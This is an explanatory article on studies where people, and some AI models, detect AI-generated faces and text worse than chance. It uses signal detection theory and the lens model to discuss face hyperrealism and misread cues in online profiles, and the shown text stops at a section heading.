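# Why human judges sometimes detect AI-generated content worse than chance

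## How detection is scored and what "worse than chance" means

Human detection of AI-generated content is people's ability to tell text, pictures, voices, music and video made by generative AI from those made by humans. In detection studies, researchers ask people whether items came from a human or from AI, then score the answers against the known origin. The ability matters to teachers marking essays, committees reading personal statements and anyone looking at a stranger's profile picture.

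*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 detection studies from 2025 and 2026. Accuracy ranged from 28% to 100% (the top figure came from only two poetry critics) and was usually near the 50% expected from random guessing. In some experiments, judges did worse than chance. In the face experiments of Miller and colleagues, for example, people called AI portraits human more often than they called photographs of real people human, a pattern that researchers call hyperrealism.

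Judges may score below chance for several reasons. They may notice real differences between AI and human work but mistake which is which. They may assume that work they like was made by a human, or they may just answer "human" too often. The researchers may also have chosen AI samples that look unusually human. Each explanation would produce a different pattern of errors, but a percentage below 50, reported alone, is consistent with nearly all of them. We therefore first need to know how a study calculates its percentage.

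### A typical study

*Frontier vision—language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) drew on the team's earlier experiment, which had a close to standard design. In that experiment, 1,667 adults aged 20 to 69 began with four practice portraits and learned after each whether they had been right. They then judged 20 more without feedback, one at a time, answering "real" or "AI". Ten of the 20 were photographs, and the other ten were AI recreations of photographs from the same pool, five by ChatGPT-4o and five by Google's Imagen 3. The adults gave the right answer 85% of the time, so people can do this task well under suitable conditions. Accuracy fell from about 88% among people in their twenties to about 66% among people in their sixties.

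Other studies set up the test differently. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues paired real and AI images by content, so that judges could not tell them apart by differences in the scenes shown. The 32 US intelligence analysts had unlimited time, could zoom in, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after each answer. Before any training, they were right 72% of the time. In *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025), participants rated how likely each social media post was to be AI-generated instead of answering yes or no. In a forced-choice test, judges see one AI item and one human item together and say which is which.

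Judges' accuracy also depends on what they know beforehand. In one small study that Ramos reviewed, women identified their chat partner correctly 85% of the time if the experimenters had warned them that it might be a chatbot, and 52% of the time if they had not.

### Three results that share a name

Two numbers summarize any yes/no study that includes both AI and human-made items. The hit rate, H, is the share of AI items that a judge calls AI. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of human-made items that the judge calls AI. Reports use "below chance" for three different results based on these rates.

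Most often, "worse than chance" means a hit rate under 50%. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *Artificial faces* (2026), an announcement of an experiment with students, reports that 33% of artificial faces were correctly identified, which the university calls well below the chance level of 50%. Ramos lists a study in which 20 university language instructors had a 28% chance of recognising a machine translation, also compared with 50%. But 50% is the right benchmark for a hit rate only if the judge says "AI" half the time. Someone who ignores the items and says "AI" to 28% of them at random will have a hit rate of 28%. Whether the instructors did worse than random guessing depends on how often they called human translations machine-made. If they did so 10% of the time, they could tell the two apart fairly well, but if they did so 45% of the time, they were more likely to call a human translation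 machine-made than an actual machine translation.

The same review reports a related result for photorealistic images of landscapes and buildings. Participants spotted 63.7% of the AI images overall but only 29% of those from one generator, FLUX.1-dev. Since the judges saw the same set of real photographs, the gap between generators reflects a difference in how detectable their images were. But it doesn't show that people did worse than chance on the FLUX images, which would require them to have called more than 29% of the real photographs AI.

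Overall accuracy under 50% is a better-founded result, because it counts both kinds of item. If a share p of the items is AI, then

accuracy = p·H + (1 − p)·(1 − F).

With an even mix this becomes 0.5 + (H − F)/2, the form given in University of Birmingham notes on signal detection. Accuracy then falls below 50% exactly when F exceeds H, meaning that judges say "AI" more often to human items than to AI items. With an uneven mix, a judge whose H exceeds F can still score under 50%, and one whose F exceeds H can score well over it. For example, a judge with H = .10 and F = .20 says "AI" twice as often to human items as to AI items, but is right 73% of the time in a set where 90% of the items are human.

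The third result is negative sensitivity, which means that AI items look more human to the judge than human items do. This is the strict sense of "worse than chance", and the only one of the three that requires explaining why people would get things backwards. It is also rarer than the headlines suggest. Of the 34 accuracy estimates that Ramos compared, only one had a confidence interval wholly below 50%, while eight had intervals wholly above it. Ramos based the intervals on the number of judges rather than the number of answers, which makes them wide, so the comparison may have missed a few real reversals. However, some of the estimates are hit rates and others are overall accuracies, so a low estimate does not prove a reversal.

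### Separating ability from leaning

Signal detection theory is the standard tool for distinguishing between these results. Psychologists developed it in the 1950s for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, and it applies whenever someone has to tell two kinds of thing apart using imperfect evidence.

The theory assumes that each item strikes the judge as more or less AI-like, and that the strength of this impression varies from item to item and from moment to moment. The impressions from human-made items form a bell curve. Those from AI items form a second bell curve that overlaps the first but normally sits closer to the AI-like end of the scale. To turn a graded impression into a yes or a no, the judge sets a threshold and answers "AI" for anything that seems more AI-like than that. H is the share of the AI curve above the threshold, and F is the share of the human curve above it.

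Two separate things determine the answers. One is the distance between the peaks of the curves, which is the judge's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"). The other is where the threshold sits, which reflects response bias, a general tendency to give one answer more than the other. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, call the separation of the two the theory's major contribution to psychology, and give the formulas:

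d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

Here z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(.50) is 0, z(.84) is about 1 and z(.16) is about −1.

The formulas follow from the picture. The human curve peaks at 0 and the AI curve at d′, both have a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is k. F is the share of the human curve above k, so z(F) = −k. H is the share of the AI curve above k, so z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) cancels k and leaves d′. The neutral threshold is halfway between the peaks, at d′/2, and c is the signed distance from there to k. Stanislaw and Todorov's example has peaks 2 apart and a threshold at 0.5, which gives a hit rate of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 31%. From those rates, the formulas give d′ = 2 and c = −0.5.

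When AI is the signal, a positive c means that the judge demands strong evidence before saying "AI" and so leans towards "human". If a study treats human-made items as the signal, d′ stays the same but c changes sign. Some authors also leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, so its direction is worth checking in every paper.

### Three invented judges

Ana labels 30% of the AI items and 30% of the human items as AI. Ben labels 40% of the AI items and 10% of the human items as AI. Cara labels 35% of the AI items and 50% of the human items as AI. All three have a hit rate under 50%, so all three are "below chance" in the loosest sense of the term.

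| | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (H) | .30 | .40 | .35 |
| False-alarm rate (F) | .30 | .10 | .50 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0 | 1.03 | −0.39 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| Accuracy, half the items AI | 50% | 65% | 42.5% |
| Accuracy, 90% of items AI | 34% | 45% | 36.5% |
| Accuracy, 10% of items AI | 66% | 85% | 48.5% |
| Expected forced-choice score | 50% | 77% | 39% |

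Ana's two rates are equal, so z(H) and z(F) cancel and her d′ is zero. She cannot tell the items apart, and she leans towards "human". For Ben, z(.40) is −0.25 and z(.10) is −1.28, so his d′ is about 1.03. He misses most AI items because he is reluctant to answer "AI", but when he does, he is right four times out of five if the set is half AI and half human. For Cara, z(.35) is −0.39 and z(.50) is 0, so her d′ is about −0.39, the only real reversal of the three.

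The accuracy rows show how much the mix of items alone can change a score. Ben's abilities and habits stay fixed, but his accuracy drops from 65% to 45% when nine items in ten are AI. Out of 100 such items, he correctly labels 36 of the 90 AI items (40%) and nine of the ten human ones. A reader who saw only the 45% would put him below chance. Ana, who has no ability to tell the two apart, scores from 34% to 66% depending on the mix. H and F are proportions within each kind of item, so the mix does not affect d′ or c unless judges know or guess it and adjust their thresholds.

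Even with balanced items, percent correct can mislead. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares two people who score 84% and 74% correct on a memory test. Both have a sensitivity (d′) of about 2, but the lower scorer says "yes" too readily. The encyclopedia also warns against testing only one kind of item, which it describes as a surprisingly common mistake. A study that shows people only AI images yields a hit rate but no false-alarm rate, and sensitivity can't be calculated without both.

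Ben has real counterparts among machine judges. Kim and colleagues gave their portraits to 19 AI models under nearly the same conditions as their human participants. Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, answered "real" to 98.5% of the photographs and caught only about 18% of the AI portraits. Its c was 1.45, an extreme leaning towards "real", but its sensitivity was still positive because it called AI portraits fake far more often than photographs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 leaned the other way, with a c of −0.97. It caught every AI portrait but wrongly called 22.7% of the photographs fake. Its d′ was 3.41, against roughly 2.4 for people in their twenties, but its balanced accuracy of 88.6% was no better than theirs. The human judges had a c near zero at every age, so we can't assume that judges in every study lean towards "human".

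### Why bias cannot produce a reversal

If AI and human items look exactly alike to a judge, the two curves coincide. The same share of each curve then lies above any threshold, so H equals F and d′ is zero. Raising the threshold, so that the judge answers "human" more often, lowers both rates together, as it does for Ana. If the AI curve has the same width as the human curve but sits further along the scale, H is larger than F at every threshold. A habit of answering "human" can therefore push the hit rate down to 5% and still leave d′ positive. Laubrock (2026) makes the same point about written text in *Represented but misread*. A leaning towards "human" applies to all texts alike, so it cannot make the evidence for AI stronger in human texts than in AI ones.

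d′ is negative only when the curves are in the wrong order. A judge with a negative d′ has some information about which items are AI-generated, but her answers use it in the wrong direction. If all of Cara's answers were reversed, her hit rate would be 65% and her false-alarm rate 50%, for a d′ of +0.39 and an accuracy of 57.5% in an even mix. Reversing Ana's answers would not improve her score in an even mix, because they have no connection with the truth.

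This reasoning applies only when d′ is clearly negative. Stanislaw and Todorov note that d′ can also fall slightly below zero through sampling error or because judges mix up the response buttons. Sampling error is the bigger problem in practice. In a session of 20 items, about 41% of people who guess at random will score under 50%. If Cara judged ten items of each kind, the standard error of her d′ would be roughly 0.57, so −0.39 would be weak evidence of a reversal. With a hundred of each, the standard error would be about 0.18, and the reversal would start to look real. Large studies reduce this error by averaging over many judges.

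The measure d′ is independent of bias only if both curves are normal and equally wide, and a single pair of H and F is not enough to test that. Suppose AI portraits look as artificial as photographs on average but vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.6 against 1. A cautious judge who sets the threshold half a unit above the shared average will call 31% of the photographs AI but only 20% of the AI portraits. The formula then gives d′ = −0.33, although the typical AI portrait looks no more human than the typical photograph. Bias alone would not cause this, because the two rates would still match if the curves were identical. But bias and unequal spread together can produce what looks like a reversal, and I have found no way to rule that out from plain yes/no scores.

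A forced-choice test gets round the problem. The judge compares two impressions and picks the more AI-like item, so there is no threshold to set. With curves of equal width, the difference between the two impressions has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, which gives

d′ = √2·z(proportion correct).

By this formula, a score of 39% corresponds to Cara's −0.39. Ana's leaning towards "human" no longer shows, and she scores 50%. The judge with the cautious threshold and the less varied AI portraits would also score 50%, which is correct. A forced-choice score reliably below 50% is therefore about the clearest evidence of reversal a study can offer.

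If judges rate how AI-like each item seems, researchers can calculate how often a randomly chosen AI item is rated above a randomly chosen human one. This figure, the area under the curve (AUC), should match the forced-choice score. It can also show differences that hit rates miss. In Laubrock's pilot work, four commercial language models judged short German chat messages, and each labelled at most 16% of the AI messages as AI with every version of the prompt. Based on confidence ratings, Claude Opus 4.6 had an AUC of .69 to .90, so it usually rated AI messages as more AI-like than human ones, but its threshold for labelling a message AI was too high. GPT-5.4-mini had an AUC of .20 to .34, so it usually rated human messages as more AI-like than AI ones.

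### Cues and the lens model

A negative d′ shows that a judge is getting something backwards, but it doesn't identify what. To find out, researchers use the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed from an idea of his colleague Fritz Heider. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a framework for judgments about something that people cannot observe directly. A doctor cannot see how severe a disease is, and a reader cannot see who wrote a text, so both have to rely on cues, which are observable features only loosely related to the truth.

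Cue validity is the strength and direction of the relationship between a cue and an item's true origin. Cue use is how strongly the cue moves the judge's answer, and in which direction. Researchers can measure both as correlations. In an early application from 1955, ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of their responses to an inkblot test. The median correlation between estimated and tested IQ was .47, and the researcher could then examine which features predicted IQ and which ones the clinicians had relied on. A cue is reversed when its use runs in the opposite direction to its validity, and relying on such a cue lowers accuracy.

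The lens model equation joins the two sides. In the notation of Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, it reads

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²).

The left-hand side, r_a, is the correlation between the judgments and the truth. R_e measures how well the cues together predict the truth, and R_s measures how well the same cues predict the judge's answers. The matching index, G, is the correlation between those two sets of predictions, so it shows how closely the judge's weighting of the cues matches the weighting that best predicts the truth. C reflects agreement between the judgments and the truth that the listed cues don't explain, for instance because the judge used a feature that nobody measured.

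Consider an invented set of texts with two unrelated cues. Sentences of even length go with AI authorship at +.40, and stock phrases at +.30. A judge reads the stock phrases correctly, with a use of +.30, but takes even sentences as a sign of a careful human writer, with a use of −.50. Then R_e = √(.40² + .30²) = .50 and R_s = √(.50² + .30²) = .58. To find G, multiply each validity by the matching use, add the products and divide by R_e·R_s:

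G = (.40 × −.50 + .30 × .30)/(.50 × .58) = −.38.

With C at zero, r_a is −.38 × .50 × .58, or about −.11. The judge does worse than chance despite reading one of the two cues correctly. Ignoring sentence length would raise r_a to +.09, and giving it the same weight in the right direction would raise r_a to +.29.

R_e and R_s are never negative, so an unpredictable world or an inconsistent judge can only move r_a towards zero, not below it. A negative r_a requires a negative G, or a negative C if judges misread a cue that the researchers left out. In ordinary judgment tasks, people's use of cues matches the world rather well. Karelaia and Hogarth found an average G of .81 and a median of .91 across 259 task settings, so a clearly negative G would be a marked departure from those results.

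The equation fits detection studies imperfectly because it uses linear regression, while both the correct answer and the judge's answer are usually just "human" or "AI". *Alternative Lens Model Equations for Dichotomous Judgments about Dichotomous Criteria* (Hamm and Yang, 2016) describes the linear version as not optimal in such cases and compares it with alternatives such as logistic regression. The exact size of G in a yes/no study is therefore somewhat uncertain.

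Laubrock reports negative values for language models but not for people. On the German chat messages, 34 measurable text properties predicted authorship moderately well, with an R_e of .56. Several models that had undergone post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, had a G between −.49 and −.61. They treated long words and adjectives as signs of AI, but the students had used more of both in these messages. Human participants in a separate experiment distinguished the messages better than chance, with an AUC of .82.

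## The view that people read real differences in faces backwards

In Laubrock's work, only the language models used cues in the wrong direction. The best evidence that people do it too comes from faces. Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) argue in *AI Hyperrealism* that AI faces differ visibly from photographs and that people take several of the differences as signs of a real person. If they are right, viewers who could not see these differences would do better, scoring about 50%.

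All the AI faces in their experiments came from StyleGAN2, an older generator that Nvidia researchers published in 2020. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network makes images, a second learns to distinguish them from photographs, and the first gradually learns from the second's output to make more convincing images. Many newer image generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, and the faces they make may differ from photographs in other ways.

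### The same reversal in two groups of viewers

Miller and colleagues began by reanalysing an experiment from *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (Nightingale and Farid, 2022), in which 315 people classified photographs and StyleGAN2 faces. The set contained equal numbers of Black, East Asian, South Asian and White faces. Miller and colleagues found that participants had called 69.5% of the White AI faces human but only 52.2% of the photographs of White people. For the non-White faces, the figures were 50.5% and 51.3%, about what guessing would produce.

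These rates give an accuracy of 41% for White faces and 50% for the others. If a quarter of the faces that participants saw were White, as in the full set, their overall accuracy was about 48%. That is close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the overall average hid the reversal for White faces.

The team then ran a new experiment (Experiment 1) with 124 White US residents aged 18 to 50. Each participant saw 100 of the same White faces, 50 AI and 50 real, all of one gender. Nightingale and Farid had matched the photographs to the AI faces in gender, posture and expression, and had excluded AI faces with obvious defects. Participants viewed one face at a time for as long as they liked, answered "human" or "AI", and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They called 65.9% of the AI faces human, compared with 51.1% of the photographs. Four of the five faces they most often called human were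 AI-generated, and four of the five they most often called AI were photographs.

| Faces | AI faces called human | Photographs called human | d′ from these two rates | Mean of participants' own d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightingale and Farid, White | 69.5% | 52.2% | −0.45 | −0.59 |
| Nightingale and Farid, non-White | 50.5% | 51.3% | 0.02 | not given |
| Miller and colleagues, White | 65.9% | 51.1% | −0.38 | −0.49 |

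The last two columns differ because Miller and colleagues calculated d′ for each participant and averaged those values to get the last column, while the second-to-last column is calculated from the average rates. In Experiment 1, the average hit rate is 34.1% and the average false-alarm rate is 48.9%, so d′ = z(.341) − z(.489) = −0.41 + 0.03 = −0.38.

Averaging the rates before calculating d′ pulls it towards zero whenever participants have different thresholds. Suppose two judges each have a d′ of about −0.5. One rarely answers "AI" and has a hit rate of .07 and a false-alarm rate of .16. The other often answers "AI" and has rates of .69 and .84. Their average rates are .38 and .50, which give a d′ of only −0.31. Participants in Experiment 1 did vary a lot in how often they called AI faces human, with a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points, judging by the reported effect size.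 The mean of −0.49 therefore describes a typical participant better, but d′ is clearly negative either way.

A negative d′ can also arise when the AI and human curves have the same centre but different widths, but that is unlikely to have happened here. Participants called 49% of the photographs AI, so on average their threshold was almost exactly in the middle of the human curve. If the AI curve had the same centre, about half of it would lie above that threshold whatever its width, and participants would have called about half of the AI faces AI. They called only 34% of them AI. Miller and colleagues describe their test as a two-alternative forced choice, but they mean only that there were two possible answers. The test did not present faces in pairs, unlike the later paired tests in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray and colleagues,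 2025).

### Why the AI faces might be too average

To explain the reversal, Miller and colleagues used face-space theory, which the psychologist Tim Valentine proposed in 1991. The theory treats each face as a point in a space with many dimensions. It doesn't specify the dimensions, but one could be the distance between the eyes. The average face is at the centre, and faces further out are more distinctive. Faces are densely packed near the centre and sparse further out. Central faces are harder to remember because people confuse them with their many neighbours. People also tend to find central faces more familiar and more attractive.

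A generator learns the most common patterns in its training images and may exaggerate them. StyleGAN2 was trained on Flickr-Faces-HQ, a collection of portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr. In their *Supplemental Materials*, Miller and colleagues coded a random sample of 1,046 of these portraits and found that about 69% showed White people. StyleGAN2 therefore had far more examples from which to learn what White faces have in common, and they predicted that the White faces it generated would cluster near the centre of face-space.

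The way people use GANs can make the faces still more average. Ivory and Nightingale (2026), in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, describe a common technique called the truncation trick. StyleGAN2 builds each face from a list of numbers, w. If w̄ is the average list, truncation replaces w with

w̄ + ψ(w − w̄),

where ψ is usually less than 1. With ψ at 0.75, the setting used in *Capturing variability in children's faces*, every list moves a quarter of the way towards the average. This gives cleaner images but less variety.

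Measurements support the prediction that AI faces are unusually average. Ivory and Nightingale used 478 landmarks on each of 1,200 faces to measure how far each face was from the average real face of the same gender and race. StyleGAN2 faces were about half a standard deviation closer to that average than photographed faces were. Dunn, White and colleagues (2026), in *Too good to be true*, used face-recognition neural networks and also found that AI faces were more central.

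The explanation for the racial difference is more speculative. In the Australian National University's *AI faces look more real than actual human faces* (2023), Amy Dawel, senior author of the hyperrealism paper, attributed the difference to the mostly White training data. But the team collected ratings only for White faces, so they could not check whether the non-White AI faces were less average. They suggest comparing a GAN trained on equal numbers of faces of each race with GANs each trained on one race.

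### Which cues people misread

Even if AI faces are more average than real ones, viewers could do well by treating averageness as a sign of AI. Experiment 2 therefore examined both how the faces differed and how people had used those differences to judge them.

Miller and colleagues first chose 14 attributes to measure. Four came from face-space theory: distinctiveness, memorability, familiarity and attractiveness. Nine came from what participants in Experiment 1 said they had looked at, such as skin, eyes and symmetry. The last was age, which could have distorted the results for attractiveness and smooth skin if left unmeasured.

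Next, 610 new participants rated the faces from Experiment 1 from 0 to 100. Each person rated one attribute, and at least 20 people rated each face on each attribute. The researchers did not mention AI and excluded 44 people who guessed that some of the faces were artificial. Suspecting that a face is fake might lead someone to rate it as less familiar or less lifelike.

The team then averaged the ratings for each face and compared them with the share of Experiment 1 participants who had called that face human. Together, the 14 ratings explained 62% of the variation in this share across faces, so the judgments were far from random and followed qualities that other people could see.

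Finally, the team fitted a lens model, in which each attribute is a possible link between a face's true origin and people's answers. In the table below, a positive validity means real faces scored higher on the attribute, and a negative one means AI faces did. A positive use means people were more likely to call a face human if it scored high on the attribute, with the other attributes and the face's true origin held constant. The effect is validity multiplied by use, so it is negative when an attribute pushed people towards the wrong answer.

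| Attribute | Validity | Use | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion | −.81 | .58 | −.47 |
| Familiarity | −.52 | .21 | −.11 |
| Memorability | .64 | −.15 | −.10 |
| Attractiveness | −.54 | −.28 | .15 |
| Symmetry | −.68 | −.22 | .15 |
| Consistent lighting | −.56 | −.12 | .07 |
| Distinctiveness | .68 | .01 | .00 |
| Image quality | −.60 | −.10 | .06 |
| Expressiveness | .19 | .31 | .06 |

People read the first three attributes backwards. The AI faces looked better proportioned, more familiar and less memorable than the photographs, but people took these as signs of a real person. They read the next three correctly, judging attractive, symmetrical and consistently lit faces more likely to be AI. The cues they read backwards had a combined effect of −0.67 and the ones they read correctly had a combined effect of 0.37, so on balance the cues misled people.

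Miller and colleagues describe the last three attributes as useful cues that people ignored. This is clearly true of distinctiveness, which was one of the best clues available but had almost no influence on people's answers. It is more doubtful for expressiveness, because its use of .31 suggests that people did pay attention to it. People also relied heavily on smooth skin, which is not in the table, as a sign of AI (−.56), but it barely differed between the AI faces and the photographs (−.11), so it had little effect on their accuracy.

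The team did not report a matching index (G), but their coefficients allow a rough estimate for the group as a whole. In the regression that uses only the 14 ratings, multiplying each attribute's weight by its validity and adding the products gives G·R_e·R_s = −.36. R_s is about .79, the square root of .62, and R_e is between .81, the correlation for proportion alone, and 1, so G is roughly −.5. Karelaia and Hogarth found an average of +.81 for ordinary judgment tasks. These viewers weighted the cues about as badly as some of Laubrock's language models did.

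Miller and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict whether each face was real from the same 14 average ratings. On faces held out of the training, it was right 94% of the time, identifying 93 of the 100 AI faces and 95 of the 100 photographs. Ordinary people could therefore see the clues, even though the viewers in Experiment 1 used them badly.

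But 94% is not a realistic target for one person. The classifier had ratings from about 300 people for each face, and it learned the correct weights from labelled examples. The AI faces also all came from StyleGAN2, so the same weights might fail on faces from another generator.

### Confidence in wrong answers

Participants who made more errors on AI faces were more confident (r = .39), though Miller and colleagues had expected them to be less confident. For photographs, participants who made more errors were less confident (r = −.24).

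The team also calculated meta-d′, which measures how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. A negative value means they were more confident when wrong. Meta-d′ was negative for 59% of participants, and those with a lower d′ tended to have a lower meta-d′ (r = .48). About 51% of participants were poor at both detection and insight, with negative values on both measures. Another 23% were poor at detection but had some insight into their errors, 18% did well on both, and 8% were good at detection without knowing when they were right. With only 50 faces of each kind, an individual's d′ has a standard error of about 0.25, so some people with a d′ near zero are probably in the wrong group.

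Miller and colleagues interpret this as a Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the least competent people overestimate their ability. The two correlations do not establish that, because they would also appear if confident people simply answered "human" more often. Anyone who does so will make more errors on AI faces and fewer on photographs, whatever their ability.

Negative meta-d′ is harder to dismiss, but it may follow from the reversal itself. People are usually more confident when an impression is strong. If their impressions point the wrong way, the strongest ones will mislead them most. Suppose a participant has a d′ of −0.49 and sees equal numbers of AI and real faces. Under the equal-width model, a face that looks half a standard deviation more artificial than the average photograph has a 41% chance of being AI, while one that looks two standard deviations more artificial has only a 25%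 chance. The participant will be more confident that the second face is AI, but more likely to be wrong. This requires no lack of self-knowledge beyond not realising that the cues are reversed.

Results from a study without a reversal are consistent with this. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) tested 172 people on faces and found a d′ of +0.85. On a five-point scale, their average confidence was 3.83 when they were right and 3.51 when they were wrong. But a positive d′ doesn't guarantee that confidence is a useful guide, because the same people also had a positive d′ for voices, and there their confidence was slightly misleading. Whatever the cause, confidence in Experiment 1 was a poor guide to who could spot an AI face.

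### How well the explanation holds up

The main weakness of Experiment 2 is that it is correlational. Nobody changed a face's proportions while keeping everything else the same to see whether more people called it human. The attributes also overlap. Proportion and symmetry sound similar, yet proportion predicted more "human" answers and symmetry predicted fewer. Each coefficient describes one attribute with the others held constant, and it is hard to say what "proportional" still means after controlling for symmetry, attractiveness and smooth skin.

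This is a serious problem for the theory because proportion accounts for −.47 of the reversed cues' total of −.67. Without it, familiarity and memorability would add up to −.21, which is smaller in magnitude than the .37 from the cues that people read correctly.

The attributes also leave part of the reversal unexplained. In the lens model, the total effect of a face's true origin on people's answers was −.41, with real faces less likely to be called human. Of this, −.22 was a direct effect, meaning that people were still more likely to call AI faces human when all 14 ratings were held constant. Miller and colleagues write that the attributes explained most of the effect, but by these figures they explained −.19, slightly less than half. The attributes' share is larger in the lens model equation, −.36 of the −.41, because that equation does not include true origin as a separate predictor,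 so the ratings can stand in for other differences that nobody measured. People were therefore probably misreading something else as well, perhaps one of the features only a few participants mentioned, such as ears or glasses.

Face-space theory is also better at predicting how AI faces differ from real ones than how people will respond to them. Distinctiveness, the most direct measure of distance from the centre, had a use of only .01. Attractiveness is also supposed to follow from averageness, but people read attractiveness correctly. Dunn and colleagues likewise found that a face's centrality was unrelated to ordinary participants' answers, though super-recognisers, people with exceptional face-recognition ability, were more likely to call central faces AI.

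Ivory and Nightingale tested averageness more directly by comparing their landmark measurements with judgments from McGuire, Bohacek and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy*. They found no significant relationship between averageness and accuracy in any of 24 groups of faces, divided by source, gender and race. Each group contained only 50 faces, so a modest relationship would have been easy to miss. In all eight StyleGAN2 groups, accuracy fell as averageness rose, by about three percentage points per standard deviation, and such a consistent direction would be unusual if the two were unrelated. But StyleGAN2 faces were only half a standard deviation more average than photographs, so averageness would account for one or two points of a gap that was 15 points in Experiment 1 and 17 in the reanalysis. The landmarks capture the shape of the face but not skin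 or hair, so some other kind of averageness could matter more.

It is also uncertain how far the result extends, because the reanalysis and Experiment 1 used different viewers but the same White faces. Their agreement shows that the reversal holds for other people, but not whether it holds for other faces. Within the set, the effect did not depend on a few odd pictures. The difference was also clear when the team treated each face as one observation and compared the 100 AI faces with the 100 photographs. Removing defective AI faces probably made the rest more convincing, as with the preselected face sets in some other studies, but Nightingale and Farid screened faces of every race in the same way, so this can't explain why only the White ones produced a reversal. Whether the viewer is White doesn't seem to matter either. About 73% of Nightingale and Farid's participants were White, and Miller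 and colleagues found no significant difference between their answers and those of the other participants.

Two experiments with newer generators gave opposite results. Ivory and colleagues tested faces of several races made with Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, and found no reversal. Participants called about 74% of the photographs real but only 43% of the AI faces. They also rated the photographs slightly less distinctive than the AI faces. This fits Miller and colleagues' theory, since AI faces that don't look unusually average should not seem unusually human.

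Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, did find a reversal, which is harder to reconcile with the theory. They gave ChatGPT 96 photographs, divided equally among Black, White, East Asian and South Asian people, and asked it to create a fictional person to match each one. They then adjusted the brightness, colour and blur of the AI images to resemble the originals. Their 110 participants were right only 43% of the time and had an average d′ of −0.50, almost the same as in Experiment 1. So a reversal does not require StyleGAN2 or an all-White set of faces. Participants judged only whether each picture was real, so the results don't show whether proportion, familiarity and memorability misled them too.

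## The view that readers take clear and pleasing writing for human writing

Readers may make the same kind of mistake with text that viewers made with faces. Two studies support this view, both using language models that are now several generations old. In the first, people judging online profiles relied on a mixture of good and bad cues and were right about 50% of the time. In the second, people judging poems liked the AI ones better, called them human more often than poems by famous poets, and were right slightly less than 50% of the time.

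### What readers looked for in online profiles

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023) reports six experiments with 4,600 participants and 7,600 self-presentations, the short texts in which people introduce themselves online. The human texts came from Airbnb hosts, users of the dating site OkCupid and freelancers on Guru.com. To make the AI texts, the researchers further trained two OpenAI models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, on tens of thousands of real profiles from the same sites. GPT-2 wrote the host profiles and GPT-3 wrote the rest.

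In the three main experiments, each participant read 12 or 16 profiles, half of them AI-generated, and rated each on a five-point scale from "definitely AI-generated" to "definitely human-written". The team counted "not sure" as suspicion of AI, which split the answers almost evenly (46% suspicious, 54% human). This makes the criterion hard to interpret, because some "AI" answers were abstentions, but results on the full scale were similar.

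In the host experiment, participants were right 52.2% of the time. In the dating experiment, half the participants could earn a $3 bonus, on top of a $1.40 payment, by getting at least nine of 12 profiles right. They scored 51.6%, compared with 51.4% for those with no bonus. In the freelancer experiment, half the participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. They scored 51.2%, compared with 50.3% for those who got no feedback. Neither difference was significant.

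Participants agreed with one another slightly more than chance would produce (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.07, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Since they agreed without being right, Jakesch and colleagues concluded that they shared some mistaken ideas about how AI writes. When asked to explain one of their judgments, 40% mentioned content, such as family or life experiences, 28% mentioned grammar and 24% mentioned tone.

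People can be wrong about their own reasons, so the team also measured the texts. Software counted features such as pronouns and long words, and 1,300 other crowdworkers marked profiles that seemed nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. The team then fitted two regressions with the same 15 features, one to predict whether readers would suspect AI (cue use) and one to predict whether the profile was AI-generated (cue validity). An odds ratio above 1 means that the feature was associated with higher odds that readers suspected AI, or that the profile was AI-generated. The table shows ten of the features.

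| Feature | Readers suspect AI (odds ratio) | Text is AI (odds ratio) | How readers used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | 1.11 | 1.23 | Correctly |
| Repetition | 1.08 | 1.47 | Correctly |
| Conversational words | 0.95 | 0.90 | Correctly |
| Grammatical errors | 1.05 | 0.85 | Backwards |
| Rare word pairs | 1.04 | 0.67 | Backwards |
| Long words | 1.03 | 0.78 | Backwards |
| Contractions | 0.95 | 1.13 | Backwards |
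| First-person pronouns | 0.93 | 0.99 | No real link to origin |
| Family words | 0.91 | 1.01 | No real link to origin |
| Second-person pronouns | 1.06 | 0.97 | No real link to origin |

Readers correctly took nonsense and repetition as signs of AI writing. But they also suspected profiles with bad grammar, long words or unusual word pairs, all of which were more common in human writing. Crowdworkers found grammatical problems in 19.6% of the human profiles and 14.8% of the AI ones. Readers took mentions of family and the word "I" as signs of a human writer, although these were as common in the AI profiles as in the human ones.

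### How mistakes can hide behind a score of 50%

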